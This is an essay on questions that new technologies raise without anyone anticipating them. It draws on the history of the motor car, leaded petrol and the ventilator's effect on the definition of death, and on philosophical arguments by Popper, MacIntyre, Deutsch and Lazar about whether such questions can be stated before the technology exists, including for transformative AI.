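# Unanticipated questions raised by transformative technologies, and how to prepare for them

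## Kinds of unanticipated question

An unanticipated question is one that people face because of a new technology but that nobody raised before it arrived. Some of these questions concern facts, such as whether a fuel additive harms the people who breathe its fumes. Others concern what the law should allow, or what an ordinary word means, as when the mechanical ventilator made doctors ask whether a patient with a beating heart could be dead. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have studied how such questions arise since at least the 1930s. Forecasters and safety researchers have a more practical interest, because a forecaster can put a probability only on a question that somebody has written down, and a safety researcher designing a test usually starts from a list of things that might go wrong.

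Transformative technologies, which change how a whole society lives and works, raise many unanticipated questions. Artificial intelligence is the main current example, but the car is a better one for introducing the vocabulary because historians can trace the questions it raised from beginning to end.

### Four states of a question

At any given date a question is in one of four states.

| State | What it means at that date | What a forecaster can do |
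|---|---|---|
| Answered | People have raised it and settled it well enough to act on the answer | Look the answer up |
| Open | People have raised it and have not settled it | Estimate a probability |
| Unasked | People could have stated it with the concepts of the time, but nobody raised it | Search for it; once found, it is open |
| Unformulable | Nobody could yet state it, because a concept or fact it depends on did not exist | Prepare in general ways, without knowing the question |

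By 1900, people already knew that an engine could drive a carriage along an ordinary road. In *Anticipations*, his forecast of the new century, the novelist H. G. Wells (1902) mentions a steam carriage on a French high road as early as 1769, and motor trucks were delivering parcels as he wrote.

People argued in print about how far the car would replace the horse. In July 1899 the editor of the Waterford Star, a small Ontario newspaper, considered the question for farmers who bred horses in *The Horseless Carriage and The Farmer*. He thought the common horse would lose its work in the towns, but he ruled out "an entirely horseless age" and advised his readers to raise fewer and better animals. That December a Buffalo News writer joked that the horse would have to go very fast "if he hopes to hold his own against automobiles", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newspapers Turn the Page to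 1900*. Wells went further than either and saw nothing to stop the removal of all horse traffic from city streets.

Who should give way to whom in those streets was an unasked question. It required no new concept, because right of way was an old idea and pedestrians, horses and streetcars already shared the road by custom. Norton (2008) finds in *Fighting Traffic* that ideas about what American city streets were for were stable in 1900 and that the car unsettled them. Americans fought over the question between about 1915 and 1930. In 1921 a newspaper editor in Providence wrote that all the classes of modern traffic could not safely share one right of way, and in 1922 the Engineering News-Record called for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for". By 1930 most street users accepted that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles.

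No historian could prove that nobody raised the question in 1900, since a single letter to a newspaper would refute the claim. Norton also notes that street users disagreed about the purpose of streets before the car came. But well-informed people discussed related issues without stating the question. Wells predicted that motor omnibus companies, slowed down by horses, would win the power to build private roads, leaving the ordinary road to horses and pedestrians. On such a private road, nobody would have to decide whether a driver yields to a child. Britain set up a Royal Commission on Motor Cars in 1905. Its terms of reference, printed in full in The Gazette, the government's official journal, covered the working of the existing Motor Car Acts, the law abroad, possible amendments, damage to the roads, and extra charges on motorists. The commissioners could have considered the purpose of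 streets as part of possible amendments, but the main recommendations listed in The Spectator (1906) deal with speed limits, a fuller duty to stop after an accident, and spending motor taxes on better roads. People seem to have been more concerned about dust, which an officer of the Automobile Club called the chief cause of the feeling against cars, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905).

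People often don't ask a question because custom has given them an answer they take for granted. In 1900, the purpose of streets was so familiar that people had no reason to ask what streets were for. Questions that have been answered in this way can become open again.

In 1900 nobody could have asked whether lead in petrol lowers children's IQ, because neither leaded petrol nor IQ existed. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905, and the psychologist William Stern proposed the intelligence quotient in 1912. According to EBSCO, Thomas Midgley of General Motors found on 9 December 1921 that tetraethyl lead stops "knocking", the premature explosion of fuel in an engine. Smithsonian Magazine dates the first sale of leaded petrol to February 1923. The question could have been asked from then on, but it got little attention for decades. In 1943 the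 Boston researchers Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported that children who had recovered from lead poisoning did badly at school. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported lower intelligence scores in children who had more lead in their milk teeth but no symptoms. Later research established that lead does lower IQ.

The line between unasked and unformulable questions is less sharp than the table suggests. Somebody in 1900 could have asked whether the fumes of motor cars would harm the people who breathed them. Wells complained of the "exasperating trail of stench" and trusted engineers to get rid of it. People had long known that lead was toxic (Sutton, *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*), and chemists had made tetraethyl lead in the 1850s. But nobody had a reason to connect lead with fuel, or a way to measure a loss of ability too small for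 a doctor to notice. A useful test is whether the question can be paraphrased in the language of the time without losing any of its meaning. The word "jaywalker" came after 1900, but a person could already have asked then whether the police might forbid people to cross a street wherever they liked. Any paraphrase of the question about leaded fuel and IQ turns it into the much vaguer question about fumes. Anyone who lists questions in advance has to phrase at least some of them that vaguely.

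### Consequences and unlikely events

The sociologist Robert K. Merton's "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936) is the classic treatment of a related idea, the unforeseen outcomes of deliberate acts. A consequence is something that happens, whereas a question is something people have to find out or decide, and either can be a surprise without the other. The Waterford Star's editor reported that horse prices in the United States had fallen by about half in eight years, costing their owners five hundred million dollars. Farmers still faced the same question as always, how many animals to raise and of what quality. By contrast, anyone in 1900 could foresee that fast, heavy machines would meet people on foot in the street, but the surprise was having to decide which of the two belonged there.

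Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences also apply quite well to unanticipated questions. They include ignorance, error, and what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the immediate result so much that he does not consider what else may follow. This last cause can leave questions unasked even when the people involved have all the knowledge they need.

An unlikely event differs from both, because a forecaster has already thought of it and given it a low probability. The editor who ruled out a horseless age had asked the question and answered it too confidently, and a reader could compare his answer with Wells's. When no one has asked the question, there is no probability to correct. A forecaster can give excellent estimates on every question put to him and still miss an unasked one, and the miss will not appear in his record.

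### Policy vacuums and conceptual gaps

*What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), an essay by the philosopher James Moor, addresses why some technologies raise so many new questions. He argued that computers let people do things they could not do before, and that often no rule covers the new action or the existing rules seem inadequate. He called this a policy vacuum. Applying a moral theory seldom fills it, because the underlying concepts tend to be muddled.

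Moor's main example is the protection of computer programs. A lawmaker who wants to protect them must first settle what a program is. It may be property, or it may be closer to an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. If it is property, it may be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which falls under patent law. The version that only a machine can read may or may not count as a copy of the version that a person can read. He observed that these choices even affect the facts, since they determine when two programs count as the same. The theft of an office computer raises no such difficulty, because the law of theft already covers it and it is incidental that the stolen object is a computer.

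Moor traced the vacuums to what he called logical malleability, meaning that people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. He therefore expected computers to spread into almost every activity and change many of them. He thought this would happen in two stages, as in the Industrial Revolution, and that each stage could be recognised by the questions people ask. While a technology is being introduced, they ask how well it does a familiar job. Once it has become part of the activity, they ask what the activity is. In the American presidential election of 1984, the television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. The question changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is.

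The motor car went through the same change. In 1899 people asked how well it did the work of a horse, and by 1922 they were asking what a street is for. Since a car is not logically malleable, the pattern must be more general than Moor's explanation of it. A forecaster can use the pattern to judge roughly when to expect questions about purpose and which activities to examine, but not to work out the questions themselves. Moor offered the second stage as a conjecture, though some of his guesses, such as work that consists of instructing a computer to do a job, describe much office work today.

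Philosophers have since sorted the muddles into types. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues describe three. A conceptual gap occurs when a technology creates a situation that no existing concept fits. For example, people feel upset when someone kicks a humanlike robot, as they would for a person, yet they also want engineers to design it responsibly, which is not how anyone treats a person. In a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts both fit. A genetically modified tomato, for instance, is both natural and artificial. In a conceptual misalignment, the concepts no longer agree with people's values. If nobody controls an autonomous drone that strikes the wrong target, the usual link between control and responsibility implies that nobody is to blame, which most people find unacceptable. Of the three,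 gaps are the most likely to leave people unable to formulate a question, because in an overlap they at least have words for their disagreement.

### The Collingridge dilemma and lead time

Even a question that somebody could have asked early may come up too late for the answer to change much. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the formulation quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can still control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge attributed the later difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the established one. The law article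 *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political mechanism, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct control.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in Collingridge's argument, about time, knowledge, and the power of those who would control a technology. They doubt that any of the three holds generally, and note that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. The history of leaded petrol gives their doubts some support. In 1922, before the first sale, a Du Pont executive described tetraethyl lead as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin", and scientific experts were warning of the risk to the public. Large-scale manufacture still began around 1923. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on gas warfare, estimated that thirty tons of lead a year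 would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, and Midgley joked about the health concerns. The critics knew of the general danger from the start but lacked power, and their campaign lasted almost as long as leaded petrol itself, about a century.

Whether a question is early or late depends on its lead time, which is the time from its first clear statement to the date when somebody must make a decision that depends on the answer. Lead time is negative if the decision came first. In practice, lead time matters more than surprise. A question that surprises everyone does little damage if ten years remain before anyone has to act on the answer, and a late question does harm only where a decision has already been made, including a decision by default, such as letting sales continue.

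Lead time can be measured only between a specific question and a specific decision. The question of what streets were for came too late for the decision to let cars into them, and Norton describes a "wave of blood, grief, and anger" in the 1920s. It came in time for the decision to rebuild cities around the car, since most of the rebuilding still lay ahead, and Americans argued about it before they chose. With leaded petrol, the general question of poisoning came at most about a year before the first sale, and the company went ahead anyway. The question about children's intelligence came twenty years after the first sale, counting from Byers and Lord, or fifty-six years after, counting from Needleman.

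A lead time can be lengthened by stating the question sooner or by delaying the point at which the decision becomes hard to reverse. Collingridge worked mostly on the second. The remedies Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and choosing technologies that perform almost as well when their planners turn out to be wrong. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

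## Can a question be stated before its technology exists?

The surest way to lengthen a lead time would be to state the question before the technology exists. Several philosophers have given arguments that seem to make this impossible. Most of them were attacking predictions about history and did not discuss questions, so their arguments need some assembly. Put together, they run like this:

1. A question about a technology has to describe the technology.
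2. Nobody can describe a technology without knowing how it works.
3. Nobody can know today what people will discover only later.
4. So nobody can state a question about a technology that depends on a later discovery.

Karl Popper argued for the claim about later discoveries, and Alasdair MacIntyre for the claim about description.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief that laws of history let people predict its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, summarizes the argument in the book's preface. Popper argues that human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

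The argument depends on Popper's claim about the growth of knowledge, which he defends briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Somebody who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. Popper conceded that this was not a proof but said he had one, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He concluded there that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

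The short defence is weaker than it looks. A critic in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares it to a professor telling a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question he does not know the answer to. That is true of such questions, but the exam may not contain any. Similarly, nobody has future knowledge yet, by Popper's definition, but it does not follow that there will be any, or that it will matter to a particular question. The critic would still bet, as would almost anyone, that unexpected discoveries will keep changing history. But that bet rests on experience, which also gives a forecaster some idea of which fields change quickly. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but finds that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of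 historicism. This seems fair, since anyone who expects knowledge to continue to shape history is already making a general forecast about history.

Popper also limited his conclusion, and this limit matters more here than either objection. He claimed to have refuted predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he thought most predictions in natural science take this form. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike any modern society. A "what if" question makes the invention a condition, so the person asking it is not predicting a discovery.

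### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher MacIntyre went further than Popper by arguing about describing an invention as well as predicting it. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it. If this holds for every invention, nobody can ask a question about a machine that hasn't been invented, because nobody has the words for it.

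MacIntyre wanted to explain why social scientists have found no laws like those of physics. His earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), had argued that their subject lacks the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. *After Virtue* adds three more sources of unpredictability. People cannot predict choices they have not yet made, they try to outguess one another as players do in a game, and accidents happen. None of these stops anyone from asking a question. A general who cannot predict the enemy's next move can still ask what it will be. Only the wheel example poses a problem for stating questions early.

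### Describing what an invention does

The wheel is a convenient example for MacIntyre because it is so simple that describing it nearly tells you how to make one. Most inventions can be described by what they do for people, separately from how they work. The Stone Age speaker could have said that one day a single man would move a load that now takes ten. The listener would have understood him, and neither would have invented anything. The speaker could also have asked what the other nine men would do. As the Mises Wire critic mentions, people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

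People can ask many questions about a technology knowing only what it would do. Anyone who knew what a bomb, a city and a war were could have asked in 1900 what would happen if one bomb could destroy a city. The question requires no physics, and writers asked versions of it well before 1945. A person could then ask who should be allowed to own such a bomb, whether any army could defend against it, and whether two countries that both had it would dare to fight. The argument that no question can be stated early fails because it assumes that people must know how a technology works to describe it.

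Asking about a future technology by its function has a drawback, however, because people can describe a cloak of invisibility or a perpetual motion machine as easily as an aeroplane. In 1900, people needed some knowledge of mechanisms to know which of the three to think about.

Some harms also come from how a technology works rather than from what it is for. Tetraethyl lead was added to petrol to stop engines knocking, and nobody could have predicted from that purpose alone that it would lower children's IQ. Nor does the idea of a very powerful bomb suggest radioactive fallout, which a nuclear bomb produces because of how it works. The mechanism also determines who can build the technology. If a city-destroying bomb takes an enormous factory to build, the question is how to deal with governments, but if a person can make one in a kitchen, the question is how to deal with everybody.

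Some questions could not be stated in advance even with a complete description of the mechanism. Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but argued that many human events are unpredictable because of self-interpretation, meaning that how people understand what they are doing is part of the event. The American fight over city streets is an example. An engineer in 1900 with full drawings of a 1922 car would have found nothing in them about what a street is for. That question arose because motorists and pedestrians came to see the same street differently.

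### Prediction and prophecy

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, applies Popper's argument to technology. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he says the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle because future knowledge will affect it. Somebody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly predicted that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, since people would burn much less coal and oil. He could not have known that an environmental movement would turn against nuclear energy.

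Deutsch uses the story to show how little anyone could know in 1900, but his imaginary forecaster has a good question despite giving a bad answer. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had published an estimate of how carbon dioxide affects the earth's temperature in 1896. A well-read person could therefore have asked in 1900 whether some new source of power would keep the gas from building up.

Deutsch agreed with Walker's suggestion that a legitimate prediction differs from a prophecy because it relies on a good explanation. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. One of his examples comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, published around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that there must be a continent there, because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers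 form on land, and the south has far more icebergs than the north. Deutsch recalls that Verne also predicted a ban on hunting whales, though he could not remember Verne's reason. If he is right, Verne raised the matter more than a century before the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982.

Deutsch accepts a probability only when it comes from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the earth in the next thousand years, but he thinks there is no way to estimate the chance for objects from farther away. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If Deutsch is right, people can state many questions in advance that no forecaster can usefully put a number on. A forecaster could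 reply that rough probabilities need no explanation if they turn out to be accurate, which anyone can check on questions that resolve quickly. But nobody can do this for a catastrophe a century away, and Deutsch's objection is strongest in such cases.

### How many questions are out of reach

Some questions cannot be formulated in advance, such as the one about leaded petrol and IQ. There is little evidence about how common they are. In *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes the boldest claim. He argues that every answer in science produces at least two new questions, so questions grow exponentially faster than answers. For instance, telescopes and atom smashers have helped to show that 96 percent of the matter and energy in the universe is "dark", which he calls a euphemism for ignorance. He concludes that more disruptive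 tools will raise more disruptive questions, and he expects AI, genetic manipulation and quantum computing to raise questions that nobody could have thought to ask before.

The arithmetic does not support him. Suppose that scientists start with Q questions, that they have found A answers so far, and that each answer raises k new questions. The number of open questions is then

Q + kA − A = Q + (k − 1)A.

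If each answer raises two new questions, the number of open questions grows by one with each answer. If each answer raised more than two, the number would grow by more each time, but still roughly in proportion to the number of answers. For questions to grow exponentially faster than answers, each answer would have to raise more questions than the one before, and Kelly doesn't count the questions or the answers.

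His example is also more mixed than he suggests. In lectures published in 1904, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that many stars, perhaps most, might be dark bodies, so people could already ask whether much of the matter in the universe gives off no light. But the question of dark energy, or what drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, could not arise until astronomers found in the 1920s that the universe expands. Questions about what to do with a technology also often reuse old ideas, as the question about right of way did, so a pattern drawn from physics probably exaggerates how many of them are new.

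In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse also address what nobody has thought of yet, but they start from the speed of change. They expect that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and they list the challenges that would follow. Their list includes dangers from "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" and a separate entry for unknown unknowns.

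MacAskill and Moorhouse also list inventions and discoveries from 1925 to 2025, which allows a rough check. A well-read person in 1925 could easily have described a pill that prevents pregnancy, a drug that cures infections, a telephone that fits in a pocket, an aircraft with no pilot, or a way to identify a criminal from a drop of blood, but not stealth technology, which hides aircraft from radar, because nobody had radar. The nearest description available was an aircraft that nobody can see, which leaves out radar. On this list, inventions that serve an old human want are easy to describe early, while those that respond to an earlier invention are hard.

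Most of the technologies on the list seem to be of the easy kind, but hindsight makes the check lenient. The person in 1925 would have had to pick these few functions out of thousands that he could describe equally well, most of which never came about. The check also counts technologies rather than questions, and each technology may raise dozens of questions, some about side effects that a description of its function does not suggest. Still, the check is some evidence that more questions are merely unasked than impossible to state in advance, and that finding the right ones is mainly a problem of search.

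### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) proposes a way to narrow the search. His technological horizon is the boundary of the possible futures that people can reasonably understand, given what they now know about AI and about present social, political and economic structures. Within it, he assumes that AI systems gain a capability that plausibly extends what they can do today while the institutions around them stay roughly the same, and he asks what hazards and opportunities would follow. He does not try to predict what will happen overall.

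Both restrictions are necessary. If the institutions can change freely, the researcher has to invent an entire society along with the machine. If the machine is purely imaginary, almost nothing constrains the speculation, and nobody can influence the machine's design. Lazar's method is a version of the conditional prediction that Popper allowed, limited to conditions that somebody has reason to expect.

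His main example is the language model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks without direct supervision. When he wrote, he thought that agents might stall for years, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or go far beyond people in every respect. He could ask how each outcome would affect society without knowing which would happen. He expects agents to concentrate power further because large platform companies dominate the economy that agents would enter, but he insists that this is one tendency among several and not a certainty. Agents now routinely complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which rules out a stall lasting years and makes his questions about capable agents practical ones.

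Transformative AI is a harder case, because Lazar defines it partly by capabilities whose outlines are hard to anticipate. He judges whether it lies inside the horizon by asking whether it will arise from systems relevantly similar to those people work with today, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He thinks the answer to both is yes, while accepting that reasonable experts disagree. He expects at least as much continuity in design as there is between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. He also considers the large structures of society comparatively stable, and thinks the companies now at the frontier will most likely build the technology, which gives people a means to influence it.

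A sceptic can agree that the systems will be similar but doubt that this helps much, because similar designs can have very different abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that larger training runs produce new capabilities "often in subtle and surprising ways". Someone who knew every detail of GPT-2 in 2019 would have known little about what R1 could do.

The test about the world has a larger gap. It concerns the moment when transformative AI arrives, which by Lazar's definition changes more or less every sector of society, rapidly and radically. Knowledge of present institutions would help with questions from the first months or years, but less and less with later ones. Lazar partly accepts this. He writes that if transformative AI will affect everything, it is riskier to assume the world stays constant than to let it change, and he recommends working out step by step how present society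 might turn into something else. But each step relies on the conclusions of the previous one.

The sceptic's strongest support comes from a comparison that Lazar himself makes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of AI that would amount to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Lazar says that forecasting what such a system would make possible is like predicting the outcome of asking a genie for infinite wishes. People may understand the AI quite well and still have no idea what it will discover. Popper's argument applies fully here, because a forecaster would have to predict the growth of knowledge itself.

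Lazar's partial answer is to start with institutions and ask what they take for granted. Moral and political theories assume that all persons are roughly equal in ability, and that they are vulnerable to and dependent on one another. A software agent could copy itself, merge with another agent or split in two. We can therefore already ask who must keep a promise after the agent that made it has split, without knowing what that agent might invent. Asking this takes a good understanding of promises but only a rough one of the technology. The method seems sound for questions about AI systems as new participants in society, but the sceptic's case is stronger for questions about the inventions they might produce.

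### Which states the arguments cover

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply only to questions that cannot yet be formulated. Neither gives a reason why a person in 1900 could not have asked who should give way in the street. Deutsch's argument also covers open questions, because he denies that a forecaster can properly assign probabilities to their answers without a good explanation.

Kelly treats all the questions on nobody's list as unthinkable in advance, but some of them must be merely unasked, as the one about dark matter would have been if Kelvin had not raised it. The unknown unknowns of MacAskill and Moorhouse may also be of either kind. Lazar's method can turn an unasked question into an open one. It cannot do this for an unformulable question, although it may produce a vaguer one that covers part of the same ground.

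Taylor's point about self-interpretation also applies to answered questions, because people can reopen a question by coming to see their own activity differently, as they did with the purpose of streets.

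## How early the questions about past technologies were asked

People may be able to state most questions about a technology before it arrives and still not do so. To find out how often they manage it, a researcher can work out the lead times of past questions. If Q is the date of the first clear statement and D the date of the decision, the lead time is

L = D − Q.

The researcher also needs to know when people first used the technology, to tell whether the question came before or after that.

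All three dates involve judgement. For the first clear statement, a sensible rule is to accept only a document from the time that would show a reader ignorant of later events what somebody had to decide. Further searching can only move this date, Q, earlier, so the true lead time may be longer.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

In the summer of 1952, a polio epidemic in Copenhagen was paralysing patients' breathing muscles. On 26 August the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen proposed opening their windpipes and pushing air into their lungs under pressure. Surgical teams already did this during operations, but doing it on the wards was new, according to *A Brief History of Cardiothoracic Surgical Critical Care Medicine*. The death rate from respiratory failure fell from 87 to 31 percent. The city had few machines, so medical and dental students ventilated hundreds of patients by hand,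 for several weeks according to *Diagnostic Modalities in Critical Care*. *Respirator Research at Ham Green Hospital*, a 1954 editorial, reports that doctors at a hospital near Bristol had developed an automatic respirator to take the students' place.

The polio patients were awake, so nobody wondered whether they were alive. But ventilators also kept the heart beating in patients whose brains had been destroyed by an injury or a haemorrhage. Before ventilators, such patients stopped breathing and their hearts stopped a few minutes later.

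Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, faced this situation in 1954. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) quotes his account of a comatose patient with a massive brain haemorrhage: "The question was, 'Is this patient alive or dead?'" The patient had no reflexes, did not breathe unaided and showed no electrical brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG). Schwab and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead despite the beating heart, and turned off the respirator. If his account is accurate, he asked the question and acted on the answer at the same bedside, so the lead time was roughly zero.

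The first public statement came from Bruno Haid, head of anaesthesia at the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, who sent three questions to Pope Pius XII. He asked whether doctors had to use a ventilator in every case, even a hopeless one. He also asked whether they could remove it after several days without improvement, knowing that the circulation would stop within minutes. Finally, he asked whether an unconscious patient whose circulation depended on the machine was already dead, in fact or in law, or whether everyone had to wait until the blood stopped flowing even with the ventilator running.

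The pope replied on 24 November 1957, in an address whose official Spanish text is titled *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*. He held that people need to use only ordinary means to preserve life, so a doctor could leave the ventilator off or remove it. He left the definition of death to doctors, and to anaesthetists in particular. He pointed out that inheritance, marriage and the last rites depended on the definition, since a priest can validly give the last rites only to the living.

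Pope Pius XII thought there was reason to believe that human life continues as long as its vital functions do, even with artificial help, and that in cases of insoluble doubt people should presume that the patient is alive. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) therefore slightly overstate the case in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* when they write that he declined to answer the question about death. His listeners still came away with different messages. One American newspaper reported that doctors could do everything possible to keep a person alive, and another that they could withdraw artificial means.

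In 1959 the French neurologists Mollaret and Goulon named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. All their patients died of cardiac arrest within days, but they would not call a patient dead while the heart was beating. That same year Wertheimer and Jouvet, also French, described this kind of coma as "death of the nervous system". Schwab agreed with Wertheimer and Jouvet. In 1963 he proposed three criteria: fixed pupils with no reflexes or spontaneous movement, no breathing, and a flat EEG. By 1968 he had reported on 90 patients who met them, none of whom survived.

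Surgeons had meanwhile begun to need a definition of death. At a symposium in London in 1966, the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre described the criteria he had used to declare patients dead before taking their organs, and some of his colleagues considered the practice ethically suspect. In South Africa in December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant. He avoided the issue, although people often credit his operation with forcing it. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, his team stopped the donor's ventilator, waited for her heart to stop, then waited five more minutes before a state pathologist pronounced her dead.

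Henry Beecher, the head of anaesthesia at Schwab's hospital, had written to the dean of Harvard Medical School three months earlier about the "hopelessly unconscious patient". He also had a link with Copenhagen, since Ibsen had trained under him in 1949 (*Bjørn Ibsen*). In January 1968 the dean invited thirteen people to join a committee, among them Beecher, Schwab and the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray. The others included a lawyer, a historian and an ethicist.

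The committee published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* on 5 August 1968. Its criteria were that the patient does not respond to anything, move or breathe, and has no reflexes, with a flat EEG as confirmation where a machine was available. The committee wanted a new definition because such patients were a burden on families and on hospitals short of beds, and because obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. The members never quite agreed on whether these patients were really dead. Schwab now urged Beecher not to redefine death at all, while Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in a draft and wrote "death". The committee settled on saying that an organ which has permanently stopped working is "for all practical purposes dead".

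On the same day, in Sydney, the World Medical Association announced its own declaration on death. The Harvard report overshadowed it, according to *The Declaration of Sydney on human death* (Machado, Korein and colleagues, 2007).

The lead time from Haid's question in 1957 was eleven years to the Harvard criteria and twenty-three to 1980, when a conference of American commissioners wrote a model law that every state now follows as its legal and medical standard. For doctors deciding whether to switch off a ventilator in the early 1950s, it was zero or negative. Historians still dispute how much transplants contributed to the new definition of death, and the answer affects which figure to use. De Georgia argues that surgeons benefited from the definition but did not drive it, and *The concept of brain death did not evolve to benefit organ transplants* (2007) likewise traces it to intensive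 care. If that is right, intensive care doctors made the first decisions that depended on the question, beginning soon after 1952.

### Why a new word was not enough

C. Miller Fisher, another neurologist, recalled of his comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, analyse what had gone wrong with the language. They distinguish two kinds of trouble:

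- In a *conceptual gap* no existing concept fits, and Marchiori and Scharp add that this depends on how precisely people need to classify the thing. Astronomers met such a gap when they wanted to discuss planets that orbit other stars, since a planet was by definition something that orbits the sun. They coined "exoplanet".
- A *conceptual conflict* occurs when a known fact is inconsistent with a concept's constitutive principles, which are the assumptions that users of a concept normally take for granted and expect others to share. People took it for granted that there are only a few planets, until astronomers found many bodies like Pluto. They changed the definition of a planet, and Pluto ceased to be one.

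Marchiori and Scharp think that conflict is a better term than overlap, which Van de Poel and colleagues use. Concepts overlap harmlessly all the time, as "brown" and "dog" do in a brown dog. On their account the ventilator caused a conflict first and a gap afterwards. Doctors had treated a person who did not breathe unaided as dead and a person with a beating heart as alive, and some patients on ventilators now met both tests. Experts removed the conflict by redefining death in terms of brain activity. This left a gap, because there was no word for a dead patient with a beating heart, and "brain death" filled it. The stages can be put in one table:

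| Breathes unaided | Heart beats | Brain active | Before ventilators | With ventilators | After the redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| No | Yes | Yes | Did not last | Conflict | Alive |
| No | Yes | No | Did not last | Conflict | Dead (gap, later "brain dead") |
| No | No | No | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Marchiori and Scharp admit to idealising the history, and this is visible in the second row. Neither the Copenhagen polio patients nor the patients whom doctors had kept alive in iron lungs since the late 1920s breathed unaided. If that had been enough to make a person dead, the conflict should have appeared with them, but it appeared only with patients who were also permanently unconscious. Doctors must therefore have assumed more about death than they had ever stated, and the ventilator revealed the assumption.

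The order of events is also less tidy. Mollaret and Goulon named these patients' condition nine years before the Harvard committee redefined death, though they described it as a coma and not as a kind of death. Marchiori and Scharp class the ventilator conflict as severe, meaning that no stopgap could help while people looked for a solution. Yet doctors used *coma dépassé* as a diagnosis for some years, and sixteen years passed between Copenhagen and the Harvard report.

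The distinction still matters to anyone trying to state questions early. In a conflict, people already have the words they need. Haid could ask whether his patients were dead using only terms that any doctor in 1900 would have understood. Unlike a gap, a conflict also leaves a clue in advance, in the form of two tests that have always agreed. Heartbeat and breathing had always stopped within minutes of each other, so a doctor could have asked what would happen if a machine separated them.

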